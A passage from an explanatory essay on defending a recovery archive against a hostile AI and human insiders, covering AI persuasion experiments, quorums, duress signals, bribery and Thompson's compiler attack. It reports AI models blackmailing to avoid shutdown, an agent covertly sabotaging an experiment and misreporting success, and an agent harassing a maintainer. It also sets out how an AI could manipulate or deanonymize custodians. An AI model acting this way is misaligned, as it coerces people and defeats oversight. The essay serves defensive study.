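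These games prove very little, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the opponents had been a random sample, three wins in five games would fit a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. Since the transcripts are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the gatekeepers became convinced that release was right or gave in for another reason, such as wanting to draw attention to the danger. A gatekeeper who releases a pretend AI also loses only money, although people offered Yudkowsky stakes of thousands of dollars before the three later games. A gatekeeper guarding a real AI would have far more to lose, but the AI could also offer more, such as a working cure.

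The rules also remove most of the protections that an archive would have. A single gatekeeper has full authority to release the AI and may not consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can simply announce that the week has passed. Yudkowsky suggested a variant much closer to custody, in which any member of a committee can release the AI alone but is authorized to do so only jointly with the others. The AI could talk to any member in secret, and that member could report the conversation truthfully or falsely. He left others to try this variant.

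The games do undermine the belief that a firm resolution is enough to resist persuasion. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who said they could not imagine being persuaded, and some people with that kind of confidence lost.

### What experiments have measured

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after. One version of GPT-4o moved ratings by an average of 11.8 points compared with a control group. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than seven other strategies, while giving them personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

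In the same study, a small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9 when a second program picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Many models of this kind can run on a laptop, so a hostile AI that survives only in fragments might still be able to argue after being cut off from data centers.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI can talk people into mistakes. They gave 1,242 participants a quiz because its questions, unlike political ones, have correct answers. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it and 35% of the time when a person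 did. Some would have made the same mistakes alone, so persuasion accounts for only part of each figure. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Salvi and others in *Nature Human Behaviour*, in which an AI was more likely than human persuaders to increase agreement.

Not every comparison favors the AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied widely and that much of the variation came from context. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested people under conditions that gave them a very good chance to win. It matched AI models against several groups, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and earned bonuses for success. The debaters then had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed them what the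 AI would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 |

AI can also get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In experiments that compared the AI with human canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI increased the average gift by about 21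 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The petition results suggest that an AI could pressure custodians without speaking to them. It could persuade a frightened public to demand that the archive be reconnected, and elected officials could then order the custodians to do it.

### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

None of these figures, including the 14-point shift in agreement, measures the chance that an AI could persuade a trained custodian to unlock a vault. The participants had no rule to break, no colleague watching them, and at most a few pounds or some unwanted email at risk. The researchers also paid them to keep talking, whereas a custodian can walk away.

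That chance could be lower than the experiments suggest, but it could also be higher, because a hostile AI might be more capable than any model tested. It could also spend months on one custodian instead of 14 minutes, and it could point to a real disaster.

Changing someone's mind also seems to be different from getting them to act. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between the two. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had disagreed with the petition, but it gained signatures mostly among people who already supported it. By analogy, the custodian most at risk may be one who already thinks the rules are too strict but has never acted on that belief. Archives should give these custodians a proper way to propose changes, partly so that other people learn of their doubts before an AI does.

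Building a person's commitment gradually was one of the more effective ways to get signatures. An archive that opens in stages could make this easier, because a custodian who has approved an inspection and then a copy may feel committed to approving reconnection. Each stage should therefore require new evidence, and the vote on reconnection should include people who did not vote on the earlier stages.

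An AI can also gain influence over custodians by building a long record of good advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they came to follow a reliable adviser 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one.

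Custodians might get years of sound advice from an AI about humidity and film storage, with plenty of feedback to confirm it. They might then ask it about reconnection, where feedback would come too late. In the same experiments, advisers with a perfect record could still talk people into false answers. An archive's advisory software should therefore have no part in decisions about access, however well it has performed.

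### Whether several custodians are harder to persuade than one

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, whose RAND argument about Alice and Bob appeared in the previous section, also hypothesize that persuasion is never certain to work, so an AI that relies on persuading people risks failure and detection. Requiring several people to authorize an action, or to combine shares of a secret, makes the AI's task harder because it has to persuade each of them.

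If an AI has a 20% chance of persuading any one custodian, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of persuading three particular custodians is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. Under a 3-of-7 quorum, its chance is 14.8%, because it can try all seven custodians and needs to persuade only three. Under a 5-of-7 quorum, the chance is about 0.5%.

The larger problem is that the custodians' chances of being persuaded may not be independent. Suppose each custodian has a 20% chance of being persuaded overall, which includes a 5% chance that the AI finds an argument that convinces everyone. The chance of persuading three particular custodians is then about 5.4%, compared with 0.8% if their chances were independent. With ten custodians it is still about 5%, because adding custodians doesn't protect against an argument that convinces everyone.

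Nobody knows how large that shared chance is, since none of these experiments tested groups who had to agree. But when Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants in the experiments with debaters by demographic, political and psychological traits, the AI was significantly more persuasive than people in 45 of the 49 subgroups. This gives little reason to expect a mixed committee to contain someone immune, although it does not show that one argument would work on everybody, because the AI could adapt each conversation.

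The argument most likely to convince every custodian is a true one. If people are dying for lack of clean water, all seven custodians should find that persuasive, and the archive would be useless if they did not. Custodians therefore need a way to discover what the AI has left out of a true argument.

Safeguards of this kind face broader objections. Attackers have already reached computers with no network connection, as they did in Iran with the Stuxnet malware, and encryption fails if someone can talk a key holder into helping. Several of the technical barriers therefore depend on people resisting persuasion. Building and retesting layers of human approval may also take years, while an AI could improve much faster. And a society has far too many power stations, laboratories and water systems to have a committee oversee each one. This last objection is weaker for an archive, which has only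 a handful of sites and can operate slowly.

### Limiting what reaches the custodians

The most direct defense is to keep the AI from talking to custodians. Custodians have phones and ordinary lives, so nobody could enforce this over decades. The restriction would have to begin as soon as anyone suspects a hostile AI. From then on, custodians would discuss the archive only in person or on paper.

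Partial limits help somewhat. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 50 words per message and 90 seconds per reply, its persuasive effect fell by about 30%, to the level of the coached debaters. Their earlier study of political issues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. Custodians who accepted only short written statements and never answered them would probably face weaker but still real persuasion.

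Limiting the number of claims may matter more. Across the people and AI models in the debater experiments, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how persuasive it was, and accuracy made little difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. They were about as likely to feel that a persuader had made things up whether few or many of the persuader's claims were wrong.

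Custodians can't check dozens of claims in the middle of a conversation with an AI, so an archive could require every request to fit on a form with room for five. The custodians would divide the claims among themselves, check each one in person where possible, and ignore anything not on the form. Five people can do this in a day or two.

Fully isolated custodians cannot learn that the catastrophe is real. If isolation left them one source, they would depend on it heavily, and the AI could concentrate on it. One compromise is to have two people without a vote meet visitors and write separate accounts for the custodians. If the AI won over one of the two writers, their accounts might differ, and the custodians could treat the difference as a warning.

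### Waiting before acting

A delay gives custodians time to recover from a persuasive conversation. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released Tuxedage's AI, described having been in a phase of wanting to let it out, and no longer endorsed the decision after thinking it over. A custodian in the same state would do no harm if the vault could not open for another week.

The experiments also show that persuasion fades slowly. In the study of political issues, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the debater experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Neither study measured the effect after a few days. If the effect faded at a constant rate, about 80% would remain after a week, although it probably fades fastest at first. So a week's wait would not by itself do much to weaken the effect of a bad argument.

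The waiting period is useful mainly because it gives custodians time to visit the waterworks, talk to people who have not heard the argument, and look for whatever the AI left out. The AI must be unable to contact them during the wait, because nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain its persuasive effect. Liu and colleagues found that the AI became less persuasive as their quiz went on, but it was arguing for wrong answers about half the time, and a careful AI would lie much less often.

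### Different custodians and a duty to report

Choosing custodians with different backgrounds is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is weak. Knowledge seems to help a little. In the debater experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. Jones and colleagues found that the participants who best resisted persuasion scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking hard. An archive could look for this trait in custodians, but it doesn't guarantee that they will resist persuasion.

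Giving custodians different sources of information may protect them better than choosing custodians with different personalities. If one custodian relies on engineers' reports, another visits the pumps and a third talks to local doctors, the AI has to get a false premise past three kinds of checking. Reducing the chance of an argument that convinces everyone from 5% to 2% would lower the AI's chance of persuading three particular custodians from 5.4% to 2.6%. If the chance of such an argument stayed at 5%, requiring five custodians instead of three would lower the AI's chance of success only from 5.4% to 5.0%.

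A duty to report approaches may be the cheapest strong defense, if custodians obey it. Suppose the AI contacts the custodians of a 3-of-7 archive one at a time, still with a 20% chance of persuading each. Each unpersuaded custodian has a 90% chance of reporting the contact, and after one report the others refuse to listen. The AI's chance of success falls from 14.8% to about 1%. If only half of the unpersuaded custodians report, the chance is 3.3%. Contacting everyone at once would not help the AI as long as the vault opens only after a delay, because a single report could still stop the opening.

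A duty to report attempts at persuasion works only against arguments that some custodians reject. If an argument convinces all of them, no one will see anything to report. Custodians should therefore report every contact about the archive from outside the agreed channels, even if it seems sensible, before deciding what they think of it.

Custodians would need to trust that they can safely report contact from an AI, or they may keep quiet, as some missile officers at Malmstrom did about cheating. The rules should make clear that a custodian has done nothing wrong by being contacted. A report should lead to a pause and an investigation, not a permanent lock. Otherwise, an AI could keep the archive shut by contacting a custodian in an obvious way every few weeks.

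### Training people to resist

Inoculation training exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation so that they recognize real attempts. None of the persuasion experiments above trained participants to resist beforehand, so they offer only indirect evidence about whether this training would work on custodians.

In the work by Jones and colleagues, people learned to discount a bad adviser only when they found out, soon after each decision, that it had misled them. Custodians could get this kind of feedback from a drill, but not from a lecture on manipulation. In the drill, an AI or a skilled person would try to talk them into breaking a rule, and the trainers would then show them which claims had been false or incomplete. Flattery deserves particular attention because it was the tactic most closely associated with success in those conversations.

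Drills that contain only attacks would teach custodians to refuse everyone. Half the exercises should therefore involve a genuine need, and trainers should count a wrongful refusal as a failure too. Even good results would show only that the custodians could resist the AI used in the drill.

### Rules or judgment

Nobody can argue custodians out of a rule if all they do is follow the rules. Tuxedage similarly advises gatekeepers to commit beforehand to refusing, whatever happens in the game. But the people who write an archive's rules cannot foresee every catastrophe. The rules might require custodians to copy files onto computers that have since burned, or to wait for a ministry that no longer exists.

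Custodians may come to believe that the rules didn't anticipate their situation, but a hostile AI would tell them the same thing. A convincing argument for an exception is poor evidence when it could come from an AI that is very good at producing convincing arguments. Suppose that only 1 in 100 requests for an exception is justified, and that custodians hear a convincing case for 60% of the justified requests and, because of the AI, for 30% of the others. A convincing case then raises the probability that the exception is justified only from 1% to about 2%. Seeing water on the vault floor in person would raise it much more, because an AI can't easily fake that.

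How much judgment custodians should be allowed depends on the actions it would let them take. Suppose that strict rules would make custodians wrongly refuse a request in 10% of genuine emergencies, and that allowing judgment would prevent those refusals but let an AI persuade custodians in 5% of attacks. If emergencies and attacks are equally common, allowing judgment is better as long as wrongly approving a request is less than twice as bad as wrongly refusing one. That is probably true of inspecting the vault and copying public software, but it is not true of reconnection or destroying a reference copy, where a wrong approval could be hundreds of times worse than a wrong refusal.

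If a case involving one of those irreversible acts falls outside the rules, custodians could refer it to a second group that has had no contact with anyone making the request. The second group would see only the written claims and the results of the checks, and could approve an exception after a fixed wait. This would be too slow for some emergencies, such as a flood in the vault, when the custodians would have to move the film at once. The rules should therefore let them carry it to a dry room on the same site without asking anyone, but still forbid them to take it off the site or connect anything to it.

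## Insiders, bribery and coercion

A custodian who recognizes every deceptive argument an AI makes may still open the archive for money, or because someone is holding a relative hostage. Checking the AI's claims doesn't prevent this, because the custodian already knows that opening the archive is wrong.

### Four kinds of insider

An insider is someone whose authorized access lets them do harm that an outsider could not. Some insiders join an organization intending to betray it, while others turn against it later, make careless mistakes or act under threat. The archive examples and defenses below are inferences.

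| Insider | Example at an archive | Defense most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious from the start | A member of a hostile group applies to be a custodian | Background checks, and never working alone |
| Recruited later | A custodian falls into debt and accepts a bribe | Colleagues who notice changes and report them |
| Careless | A custodian charges a phone from the archive's isolated computer | Equipment that makes the mistake impossible |
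| Forced | A gang holds a custodian's family | Delays, and a need for other people's consent |

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) collected failures from nuclear plants, banks, intelligence agencies and bodyguard units, and warned against relying on background checks. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before stealing 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing. John Deutch handled highly sensitive files on an insecure, internet-connected computer while director of the CIA.

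Some insiders mean well. Oleg Savchuk allegedly put a virus into the control computers of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to draw attention to its weak security and earn a reward. An archive's custodian might similarly ruin a known-good copy by altering a file to prove that nobody would notice. Custodians who suspect a weakness should have a training copy on which to demonstrate it.

### Mistakes that a small trusted group would repeat

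The people most likely to set up a recovery archive are a few experts who know and trust one another. Such a group would be prone to several of the ten mistakes in Bunn and Sagan's guide, starting with the belief that insider threats only happen to other organizations.

In 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's government sent troops against Sikh separatists. After she received death threats, her security staff reorganized to stop an attack from outside. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because it would undermine her claim to be secular. Two of those bodyguards, including her personal favorite, killed her that October. Sorting guards by religion would have been unfair to the loyal ones. An archive could instead draw custodians from unrelated organizations, so that two people with the same grievance rarely work as a pair.

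The assassination also shows that insiders can conspire, and two-person control does little to stop them. Conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts that they describe, no respondent rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst convicted of espionage in 2001, exploited his knowledge of the FBI's defenses. He searched its internal database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided job changes that would have required a lie detector test. In a small archive, the person who designed the locks might also be a custodian and keep the access log. Someone who can't enter the vault should keep the log instead.

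A small group may also ignore warning signs, because reporting a friend is painful. In a study of computer sabotage at critical infrastructure, 97% of the insiders had already worried a supervisor or coworker, and 92% of the cases followed a setback at work such as a dismissal or demotion. Close colleagues are well placed to notice that someone is bitter or short of money. They may be more willing to tell someone outside the group if that person's first response is to offer help.

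Another of the mistakes is relying too much on one safeguard, which for archives would probably be seals. A study of 120 kinds of seal found that all could be defeated without the usual inspections detecting it, in about five minutes on average and with materials from a hardware store. An unbroken seal on a reel of film is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it, unless custodians also check the hashes of its contents.

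Bunn and Sagan chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their guide cannot show how often trusted groups fail. Bunn and Sagan consider serious insider incidents relatively rare.

### The Northern Bank robbery

On the evening of Sunday, December 19, 2004, masked men took over the Belfast home of Chris Ward, who worked in the cash center of Northern Bank. Others, posing as police officers, entered the home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. The gang held both families and sent the two men to work the next day with orders to behave normally.

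At 6 p.m., according to RTÉ's *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery*, Ward carried out a bag containing about £1 million and handed it to a man on the street, which police believed was a rehearsal. A van then made two trips to the loading bay. The gang took £26.5 million, and no one raised the alarm until nearly midnight. The families survived, though one person needed treatment for hypothermia.

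The vault had two sets of combinations so that nobody could open it alone. The robbery succeeded even though this rule was followed. John O'Connor, a former Scotland Yard commander, told the Associated Press that the rule was probably why the gang had chosen two employees.

The robbery was one of a series of "tiger kidnappings", in which a gang holds a hostage and makes a relative carry out the theft. The Irish Times' *Latest in string of similar 'tiger' robberies* observed that better electronic surveillance had not removed the risk that employees would be forced to override it. Not everyone complies. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that an extortionist strapped supposed explosives to a banker, Alan Butts, and his family. Butts drove to the bank as ordered, but called the police from there. The devices turned out to be harmless.

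After the robbery, prosecutors charged Ward with being the gang's inside man, partly because of how he had come to be on the late shift that day. Their evidence about the work schedule failed at his 2008 trial, and the judge found him not guilty, according to The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses*. Records may not show whether a custodian acted willingly or under threat. If custodians expect to be treated as suspects, they have less reason to report a threat, so an archive should promise them legal help and protection for their families beforehand.

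A larger quorum would have made the kidnapping much harder. O'Connor estimated that at least four people guarded each family. Under a 5-of-7 rule, a gang working the same way would need at least 20 guards, possibly in five cities, and one escaped hostage could expose all of them.

### Duress signals

A duress signal is a hidden sign that a person is acting under threat. For example, each line in the codebooks described earlier could contain two pairs of secret numbers, one for genuine orders and one for orders given under duress. A minister held at gunpoint would calculate the tag from the second pair. The attacker could demand to know which pair was genuine but could not check her answer.

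The signal protects her only if the response stays hidden too. If the custodians refused the order at once, the attacker would know that she had signaled. They should therefore appear to accept the order, begin the usual waiting period and quietly send help.

People may still be too frightened to use the signal. The gang in Belfast had threatened to kill the two employees' families if anyone tried to raise an alarm, and the employees spent a whole working day among colleagues without the police finding out. If each threatened custodian had an independent 50% chance of signaling, at least one would signal 75% of the time with two custodians and 97% with five. The real figures would probably be lower because all the custodians would fear the same punishment.

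A duress signal, like a report of contact from an AI, should only pause the opening. The pause should end once two people have visited the sender and found him or her safe and free to speak.

### Time locks

A time lock keeps a door shut until a set hour, even for someone with the right key. A delay lock opens only after a countdown that starts when someone enters the combination. A time lock set to office hours would have been little use in Belfast, where the gang was willing to wait all day. A week's delay would have forced the gang to hide two families for a week. If the police had a 30% chance of finding the hostages each day, they would have a 92% chance of finding them within the week.

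Some cryptocurrency wallets delay a change of ownership and allow it to be cancelled in the meantime. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026), a survey of 77 systems for recovering lost cryptographic keys, also covers commercial products. In one, a designated helper can propose a new owner for an account, and the current owners can cancel the change during the delay. An archive could give its custodians the same right, so that a person forced to start the countdown could stop it after escaping.

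Time-delay locks protect best against threats that are hard to sustain. Holding a custodian's family hostage for a week is difficult, but an AI that threatens to publish the custodian's secrets can wait a year with little effort. The lock also needs a clock that the AI can't change, which is a reason to use a mechanical one.

### Whether being unable to comply protects a custodian

Custodians seem safer if none of them can open the archive alone, because threatening one would be pointless. But this protects a custodian only if the attacker knows about the arrangement and believes it.

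A custodian who cannot open the vault will say so, but so will one who is lying to protect it, so an attacker may use violence to find out which is true. Even an attacker who strongly doubts that the custodian can open the vault might still attack. If opening the archive is worth 20 times as much to the attacker as a kidnapping costs, the kidnapping is profitable on average whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the victim can comply. The archive's operators would have to convince attackers that the chance was below 5%. They could publish the quorum rule, let outsiders watch one custodian's key fail to open the door, and show that the other shares are in different countries.

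Published exceptions, such as the root key operator's procedure for drilling open its officers' boxes, would undermine this effort.

Attackers who do believe in the rule may take more hostages, as the gang in Belfast seems to have done. Being unable to open the archive alone also doesn't protect a custodian from a demand to keep it shut, because any one custodian can comply by staying at home.

Cryptocurrency owners face a similar danger. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) describes an investor in the United States whose captors allegedly used violence to get private keys. Once a victim gives in, the transfer is technically valid and nobody can reverse it. Nobody could undo the copying of secret chip designs from an archive either. The paper recommends dividing keys among people and places, and having a policy on coercion.

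### What threats and bribes do to a quorum

A quorum rule cannot detect whether people gave their shares or votes freely. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues list the coercion of enough keyholders to meet the threshold as a weakness of systems that split a key, and note that coerced officers can satisfy an institution's dual-control rules. Designers seem to give this little attention. Of the 77 systems surveyed, 22 had threat models that mentioned collusion, but only eight had ones that mentioned coercion. The survey describes the latter figure as a lower bound because so few designs define coercion formally.

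Threats are more likely to block access to an archive than to open it, because blocking a high quorum takes fewer people than meeting it. If each custodian under a 5-of-7 rule had an independent 40% chance of giving in, an attacker could open the archive about 10% of the time and block access 58% of the time. Custodians therefore need a way to hand their role to a deputy as soon as they receive a threat.

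Bribing the five or more custodians needed to open the archive can cost less than it appears. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó described a method in 2007, in work on bribing voters. The attacker would offer each custodian £1 million if their vote to open the archive was decisive and £1,000 if it was not. A custodian who expects the others to accept may reason that refusing would forfeit £1,000 without changing the outcome. If all seven reason this way, the vote is 7 to 0, no single vote is decisive, and the attacker pays £7,000.

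The bribery scheme fails if the attacker can't see how custodians voted, because they could then take the money and vote against opening the archive. It also fails if the custodians discuss the offer and agree to refuse it. An archive could use secret ballots that an independent auditor may inspect later, and pay more for reporting a bribe than an attacker would pay for a vote that was not decisive. After a catastrophe, though, an attacker might offer insulin for a custodian's child, which no reward could match.

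### Orders from a government

Governments can lawfully compel custodians. Police can seize an archive's film, a court can issue a subpoena requiring someone to hand over documents or testify, and a secrecy order can forbid that person to tell anyone.

In 2013, the US government demanded that Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, hand over the key that protected all its users' traffic. Court orders barred its owner, Ladar Levison, from discussing the matter. After a judge imposed fines of $5,000 a day, Levison gave up the key and closed the service. The government could force Levison to do this in secret because he controlled the whole key, whereas a custodian with one of seven shares could surrender only that share.

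Spreading the shares among countries helps if no country has enough of them to open the archive or to block it. Under a 5-of-7 rule, no country should have more than two shares, which takes at least four countries. Under a 4-of-7 rule, the limit is three shares per country, and three countries are enough. Custodians of shares kept abroad must also live abroad, because a court can order a resident to fetch a share from a foreign bank.

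Splitting a decryption key among custodians in different countries protects only encrypted contents, and allied governments can demand shares on each other's behalf. Courts, like kidnappers, may also doubt that a custodian is unable to comply. In the United States, inability to obey a court order is generally a defense against contempt, but the person claiming it has to produce evidence.

A custodian under a secrecy order cannot warn the others. The rules could let anyone abstain from any vote without giving a reason, and count an abstention as a refusal. A custodian who was forbidden to explain could then at least stay out of the decision.

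Legal compulsion can be a safeguard as well as an attack. If corrupt or overcautious custodians kept an archive shut while people died, a court might be the only body able to overrule them. However, a hostile AI could use fabricated evidence to obtain a genuine court order. A public hearing where custodians could challenge the evidence would reduce this danger, so archives should prefer hosts whose courts allow one.

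### What an AI adds

Human gangs have to find their victims, watch them and keep their families under guard. An AI could do much of the searching itself, contact every custodian at once and pay people who don't know whom they are working for.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how well an AI agent could find the real person behind an online profile. They took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News whose identities were public, removed the details that directly named them, and let the agent search the web. It correctly identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases. A skilled investigator would recognize the same clues but might need hours. Each search cost between $1 and $4, so checking 10,000 accounts for a custodian's hidden debts, affairs or grievances would cost at most $40,000.

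In February 2026, an AI agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh by publishing an article attacking his character after he had rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and his job is rather like a custodian's because he decides which changes to accept. He called the agent's actions an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper" in a post quoted by Willison (2026).

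The pressure did not work, and the agent later posted an apology. But in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent. He did not yet know whether a person had told the agent to retaliate, and its operator came forward only later. Either way, he argued, one person with a hundred such agents could now target thousands of people.

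### Tests in which AI models resorted to blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several AI developers sometimes blackmailed people in its experiments to avoid being shut down. The people and companies in the experiments were fictional. The researchers gave each model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, so the results show what the models could do in a contrived situation, not how often they would do it elsewhere.

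Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic's models misbehaved as agents because their safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. By their account, the models fell back on what they had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Training on examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas lowered the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

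The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since October 2025 had scored zero on the blackmail test. That score is weak evidence for the first of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training can remove the blackmail without making a model behave much better in unfamiliar situations. They did not use this training for later models.

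In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other failures, again in simulations. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a project it objected to. It replaced a file with zeros, so that the experiment did nothing, and reported success. It admitted this only when the fictional project leader asked whether the report had left out any changes. The model covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other 11 models never did so in 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these figures, because they adjusted the scenario to draw out failures in particular models.

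An AI agent that cataloged or copied an archive's files would also be an insider, and it could do something like what happened in the sabotaged experiment. Custodians should ask it directly about unreported changes but rely on hashes it cannot alter.

### Anonymous or named custodians

An attacker cannot bribe or threaten custodians it cannot identify, but results from Lermen and colleagues suggest that anonymity is unreliable protection. Suppose that seven anonymous custodians have each left traces online, and that an AI has an independent 67% chance of identifying each one. It would identify at least five of them 58% of the time. At the 25% rate that Lermen and colleagues' agent achieved on one set of Reddit users, it would identify at least five only about 1% of the time. They note that their test profiles were easier to identify than most, so careful custodians might be even harder to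 identify. But those custodians would have to stay careful for decades while search tools improved.

Key recovery systems often neglect this danger. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found that several designs protect the key but are less detailed about hiding who the helpers are or when someone has contacted them.

Anonymity also makes it hard for the public to hold custodians to account. Outsiders could not tell whether seven anonymous custodians were still alive, or whether they were independent or worked for the same company. A hostile AI could fill some of the positions with invented people. When custodians are publicly known, journalists can investigate their conflicts of interest, and neighbors may notice if one disappears.

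Naming the custodians seems better for an archive of public software, because a dishonest or missing custodian is a greater danger there than a leak. The archive can still keep their home addresses and the locations of their shares private. An archive with secret contents could add a few unnamed deputies, provided an independent auditor has met each one in person. An attacker who threatened every named custodian would then still not know who could replace them.

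## Adding to the archive without importing compromised content

A loyal custodian may still add a compromised file, believing it is sound, so every update carries a risk. Adding nothing would avoid that risk, but the archive would gradually stop matching the machines people own. An archive last updated in 2020, for example, would lack the software for a pump controller designed in 2030.

Updating the archive less often means fewer chances to import compromised content. If each update had an independent 2% chance of introducing an unnoticed compromise, yearly updates would have a 45% chance of introducing at least one over 30 years. Updating every five years would lower that to 11%. The real benefit would be smaller, because each five-year update would contain more code to check.

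### Thompson's compiler attack

Some compromises leave no trace in the source code that people read. The classic example is the modified compiler that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Thompson started from two facts about programs. A program can contain a description of itself and use it to produce an exact copy of its own text. A compiler can also do things that are no longer written in its source code, because each new version is usually built with an older one.

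Thompson's harmless example of how a compiler inherits information is the vertical tab, a special character. A programmer has to specify once, in the compiler's source code, that the number 11 stands for this character. After that, the source code can use the character's symbol without the number, because the existing compiler already contains the number and builds it into each new version.

The attack passes on something harmful in the same way:

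1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that the compiler adds a secret password whenever it builds the program that checks logins.
2. The attacker adds another change, so that the compiler inserts both changes whenever it builds a new copy of itself.
3. The attacker builds this altered compiler once and installs it.
4. The attacker removes both changes from the source code.

Someone could now read every line of the compiler's and login program's source code without finding anything wrong. But each new compiler still contains the hidden code, because the previous compiler inserted it. An archive that stored this compiler with its clean source code would pass the attack on to everyone who rebuilt from it.

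Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, obtained Thompson's original 1975 code and ran it on a simulated computer of the period. The code is only 99 lines plus a 20-line script. Thompson had arranged for another group at Bell Labs to install the altered compiler. The group noticed something odd only because of a bug that a careful attacker would have avoided, which made the compiler grow slightly each time it compiled itself.

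Others have since carried out real attacks on compilers. Course notes from NYU describe a worm, identified in 2009, that infected the Delphi compiler and made it insert code into the programs it built. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools, and the security company FireEye estimated that this put malicious code in more than 4,000 apps.

### Rebuilding a program and comparing the results

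A build is reproducible if the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Several people can then build a program separately and compare the files' hashes. If someone has tampered with one builder's machine or swapped the finished file, that builder's hash will differ from the others.

Most programs need some work before they build this way, because compilers tend to record details such as the time, the folder or the user's name in their output. A match shows only that the file came from that source code and those tools, so people who all use the same corrupted compiler will get matching corrupted files.

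Diverse double-compiling addresses this by using an unrelated compiler as a check. Henry Spencer suggested the idea in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked it out in detail and proved that it works under stated assumptions. For a compiler that builds itself, the procedure is:

1. Check that the suspect compiler reproduces itself exactly from its own source code.
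2. Build that source code with an unrelated compiler.
3. Use the newly built compiler to build the same source code again.
4. Compare the final result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

The compiler built in step 2 will not match the suspect one, because different compilers translate the same source code into different instructions. But the two should both behave as their source code describes, so they should produce identical output when they compile the same code. If the suspect compiler secretly inserts code into its own copies, the result of step 3 will lack that code and the comparison will fail.

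A match shows that the compiler does what its source code says, so reviewers can read the source code instead of millions of machine instructions. The source code itself may still be harmful. In 2016, users discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-tracking calls to the programs it built. Wheeler notes in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the test would not normally detect this sort of thing.

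The main assumption is that the unrelated compiler, and the machine running it, do not contain the same hidden code as the suspect compiler. The unrelated compiler can be slow or have other faults as long as they do not affect the result. The defender chooses it after the attacker has acted, and can write a small one in private. If an attacker has planted matching code in 20% of the available compilers, one compiler picked at random would expose the attack 80% of the time, and three picked independently would do so 99.2% of the time.

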